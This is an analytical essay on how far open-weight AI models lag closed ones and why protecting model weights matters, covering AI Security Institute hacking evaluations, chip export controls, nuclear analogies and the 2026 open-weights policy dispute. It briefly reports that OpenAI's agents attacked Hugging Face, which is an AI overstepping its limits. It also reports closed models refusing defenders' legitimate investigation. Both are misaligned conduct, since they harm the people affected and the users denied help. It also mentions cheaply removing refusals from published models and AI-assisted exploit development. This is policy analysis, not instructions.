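Whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matches Google's Gemini 3 Pro may depend on the test. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores about 152, compared with 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and 150 for GPT-5. It is behind Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter test, but the two could count as equal under the looser one because their margins of error overlap so much.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper covering GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take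 a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a later figure for hacking, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

| What the test measured | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
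| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| Hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The general figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public tests. The index also leaves out some of the leading companies' best models, which those companies hold back. AISI's figures are probably too high, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Its simulated networks had no one defending them, so the results show how open and closed models compare but not how well either kind would do against an alert company.

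AISI also measured the gap at the open model's release, when it is smallest. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a model that was four months old. If no better open model had appeared by September, the gap would have grown to seven months.

### How much time protection buys

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and starts selling access in April, and an open model matches it in October. A thief who copies the weights in January has them nine months before everyone else can download an equivalent. Copying them in August gains only two months, and after October a thief has no reason to steal them. The developer should therefore protect a model most strictly before its release and in the first months afterwards.

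HEU becomes almost no safer over time, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A store of HEU would lose only about a millionth of its uranium-235 in a thousand years. A government that guards HEU well for fifty years and then stops has only postponed the danger, unless it has got rid of the material by then. Six months of protection might be enough for model weights, and fifty years would be pointless.

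Open models lag behind closed ones partly because companies protect their best weights, though people who raise the objection usually treat the lag as unrelated to security. If criminals could steal each new model on the day it was finished and post it online, there would be no lag. As long as protection works, it keeps people who depend on open models several months behind.

The lag could also grow, because Chinese developers have published many of the strongest open models and may publish fewer in future. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules that would restrict exports of the most advanced models. The criteria include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size threshold. Foreign customers could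 still use Chinese models through websites and apps, but a developer might need permission to release the weights.

The draft was open for public comment until 15 November 2026. Some developers had already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. If others did the same, stronger security at American companies would gain more than a few months, and Chinese companies would have more closed weights of their own to protect. Neither change would affect the models people have already downloaded.

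### Chips as the scarce input

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to a scarce nuclear input. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Computing power is also concentrated. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Chips are physical objects, so customs officers can seize them, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity in one place.

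AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they help make the dangerous product and can be reused to make more. Controls on centrifuges work partly because a country that can't build an enrichment plant can't download highly enriched uranium instead. Controls on chips can stop someone from training a model, but not from downloading one that someone else has published.

Training a model takes far more chips than running it. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that speed, the final training run for Kimi K2.5 would have required about 1,900 chips for three months. Running the finished model takes one large server. An export rule may prevent a group from getting 1,900 chips, but it almost certainly won't prevent the group from renting a single server.

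Smugglers can obtain even the larger number of chips. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and similar H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until American prosecutors broke it up. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to repeat the Kimi K2.5 run in a month. A developer needs many more chips for experiments, so a single smuggled batch isn't enough to become a frontier developer, but a nuclear regulator would consider a leak of comparable importance a disaster.

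Chinese officials value open models partly because the models weaken American chip controls, according to an essay in The Wire China. A factory or ministry with few chips can download a finished model instead of training one. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights can also win users abroad who run the model on their own chips.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Gomes would put the controls inside the chips. Each chip would sign a record of its work and limit large jobs that came without one. This could expose a secret training run. It would help less against someone who removes a published model's refusals, because that takes too little computation to trigger the limit. Millions of chips without such controls are also already in use.

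Chip controls therefore mainly limit who can train new models, and do little to keep a small group from using a model that is already public.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against borrowing from nuclear policy in general. AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas the most important strategic use of nuclear technology is in weapons. The nuclear regime is also in effect a cartel of exporters, which fails if buyers can get the product elsewhere, and AI has no input that a few countries can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, China may learn to make its own, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs.

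The third difference is that even a crude, outdated nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, while an outdated AI model gives its owner little that others don't have. This is because the value of AI rises gradually with performance. AI Frontiers adds that if open models turn out to be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, controlling the few leading companies will be less useful.

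These arguments are strong against any plan to keep AI out of other countries altogether, but much weaker against protecting weights from theft, which doesn't require the owner to control anyone else's models. The argument about older versions even supports such protection. If a model's value depends on being ahead, the newest weights are worth the most to a thief, and nobody can download those.

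Open models are already good enough for some criminals. Ding and Anderson cite research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Because those hackers didn't need to steal a model, better protection at American developers would not have helped the victims, though it may keep such hackers from getting stronger tools.

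AI Frontiers prefers relying on standard-setting bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. A common security standard for weights would fit that approach. Many of the nuclear security measures a developer could borrow, including mock attacks and the two-person rule, work without any attempt to stop the spread of AI.

### The dispute over open weights

The American debate became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter opposing such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270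 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban.

The signatories argue that open models let universities and small companies use advanced AI without paying the prices of frontier models or depending on one supplier. They admit that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that having more outside researchers examine a model will uncover more of its flaws. They also point out that thieves can steal closed models.

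The letter defends distillation as a normal technique that companies use to improve and test models. Its signatories accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a problem, and want specific laws and contracts to deal with it instead of a broad ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a developer can distil its own model or one whose owner has agreed. In practice, the owner of a closed model has to distinguish customers who are copying it from those who are only using it heavily.

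Anthropic did not sign. In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei writes that the company has never asked for a ban on open weights and would rather keep powerful chips from rivals. But he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants developers to settle such questions by testing each model before release.

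The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents supports the signatories' point about defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that closed models had mistaken the company's investigation for an attack and refused to help. The developer of a closed model could solve this by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer refusals, but it would have to approve those defenders before an emergency.

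As an example in favour of closed models, CBS News reports that Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported them. Nobody can detect and ban users in this way when a model runs on their own computers. AISI adds that a developer can't withdraw a published model if a new danger comes to light.

Gomes warns that restrictions could also reduce oversight. People who can't get an open model legally may turn to smuggled chips or foreign services that no Western regulator sees, and poorer countries would depend even more on a few American and Chinese companies. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a less convincing one against restricting the few models that could do the most harm, because users such as Brazilian hospitals don't need help writing attack code.

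The essay in The Wire China suggests that the United States and China begin their cooperation with open models. Experts in either country can download and test the same model, so neither government has to trust the other's results. That is an advantage over closed weights, which neither side would let the other examine.

Theft is a separate question from whether companies should publish weights. OpenAI and Google signed the letter but don't publish their own strongest models. A company that supports open weights still wants to choose which models to publish and to test them first, and it loses that choice if a thief takes the weights.

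### What a few months are worth

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A developer can first give a new model to selected organisations, which use it to find and fix flaws in important software before an open model with the same abilities appears. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. If a thief had taken the weights on the first day, attackers would have had the model as soon as the defenders did.

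A few months can be enough for a program that updates itself, but repairs create their own risk. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the finished update reaches users. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw being repaired, then attack people who don't have the update yet. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model several months behind the best, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Developers would therefore have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

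Hospitals and factories often run equipment they update once a year or never, so six months would help them much less. Six months would help least against a new virus, if Amodei is right that a defence takes years. For dangers of that kind, protecting weights is useful only if developers also avoid publishing equally dangerous models.

Open models may also take longer than usual to match the most dangerous closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest stages. The Decoder suggests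 that distillation may partly explain the gap.

AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months covers closed models released up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them as quickly. The average lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular dangerous ability will stay out of public reach. If an ability takes two years to appear in an open model, protecting the closed model's weights delays public access to it by two years.

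Stealing weights also avoids the time and cost of training. This matters most for a rival state that is short of chips. Suppose it has 10,000 advanced chips and would need all of them for six months to train a comparable model. If it steals the weights instead, it can use those chips to run 1,250 copies of the model from the first day, at eight chips a copy. Restrictions on chip exports do much less to hold back a rival that can steal weights, so a government that relies on those restrictions also has to make sure its own developers' weights are hard to steal.
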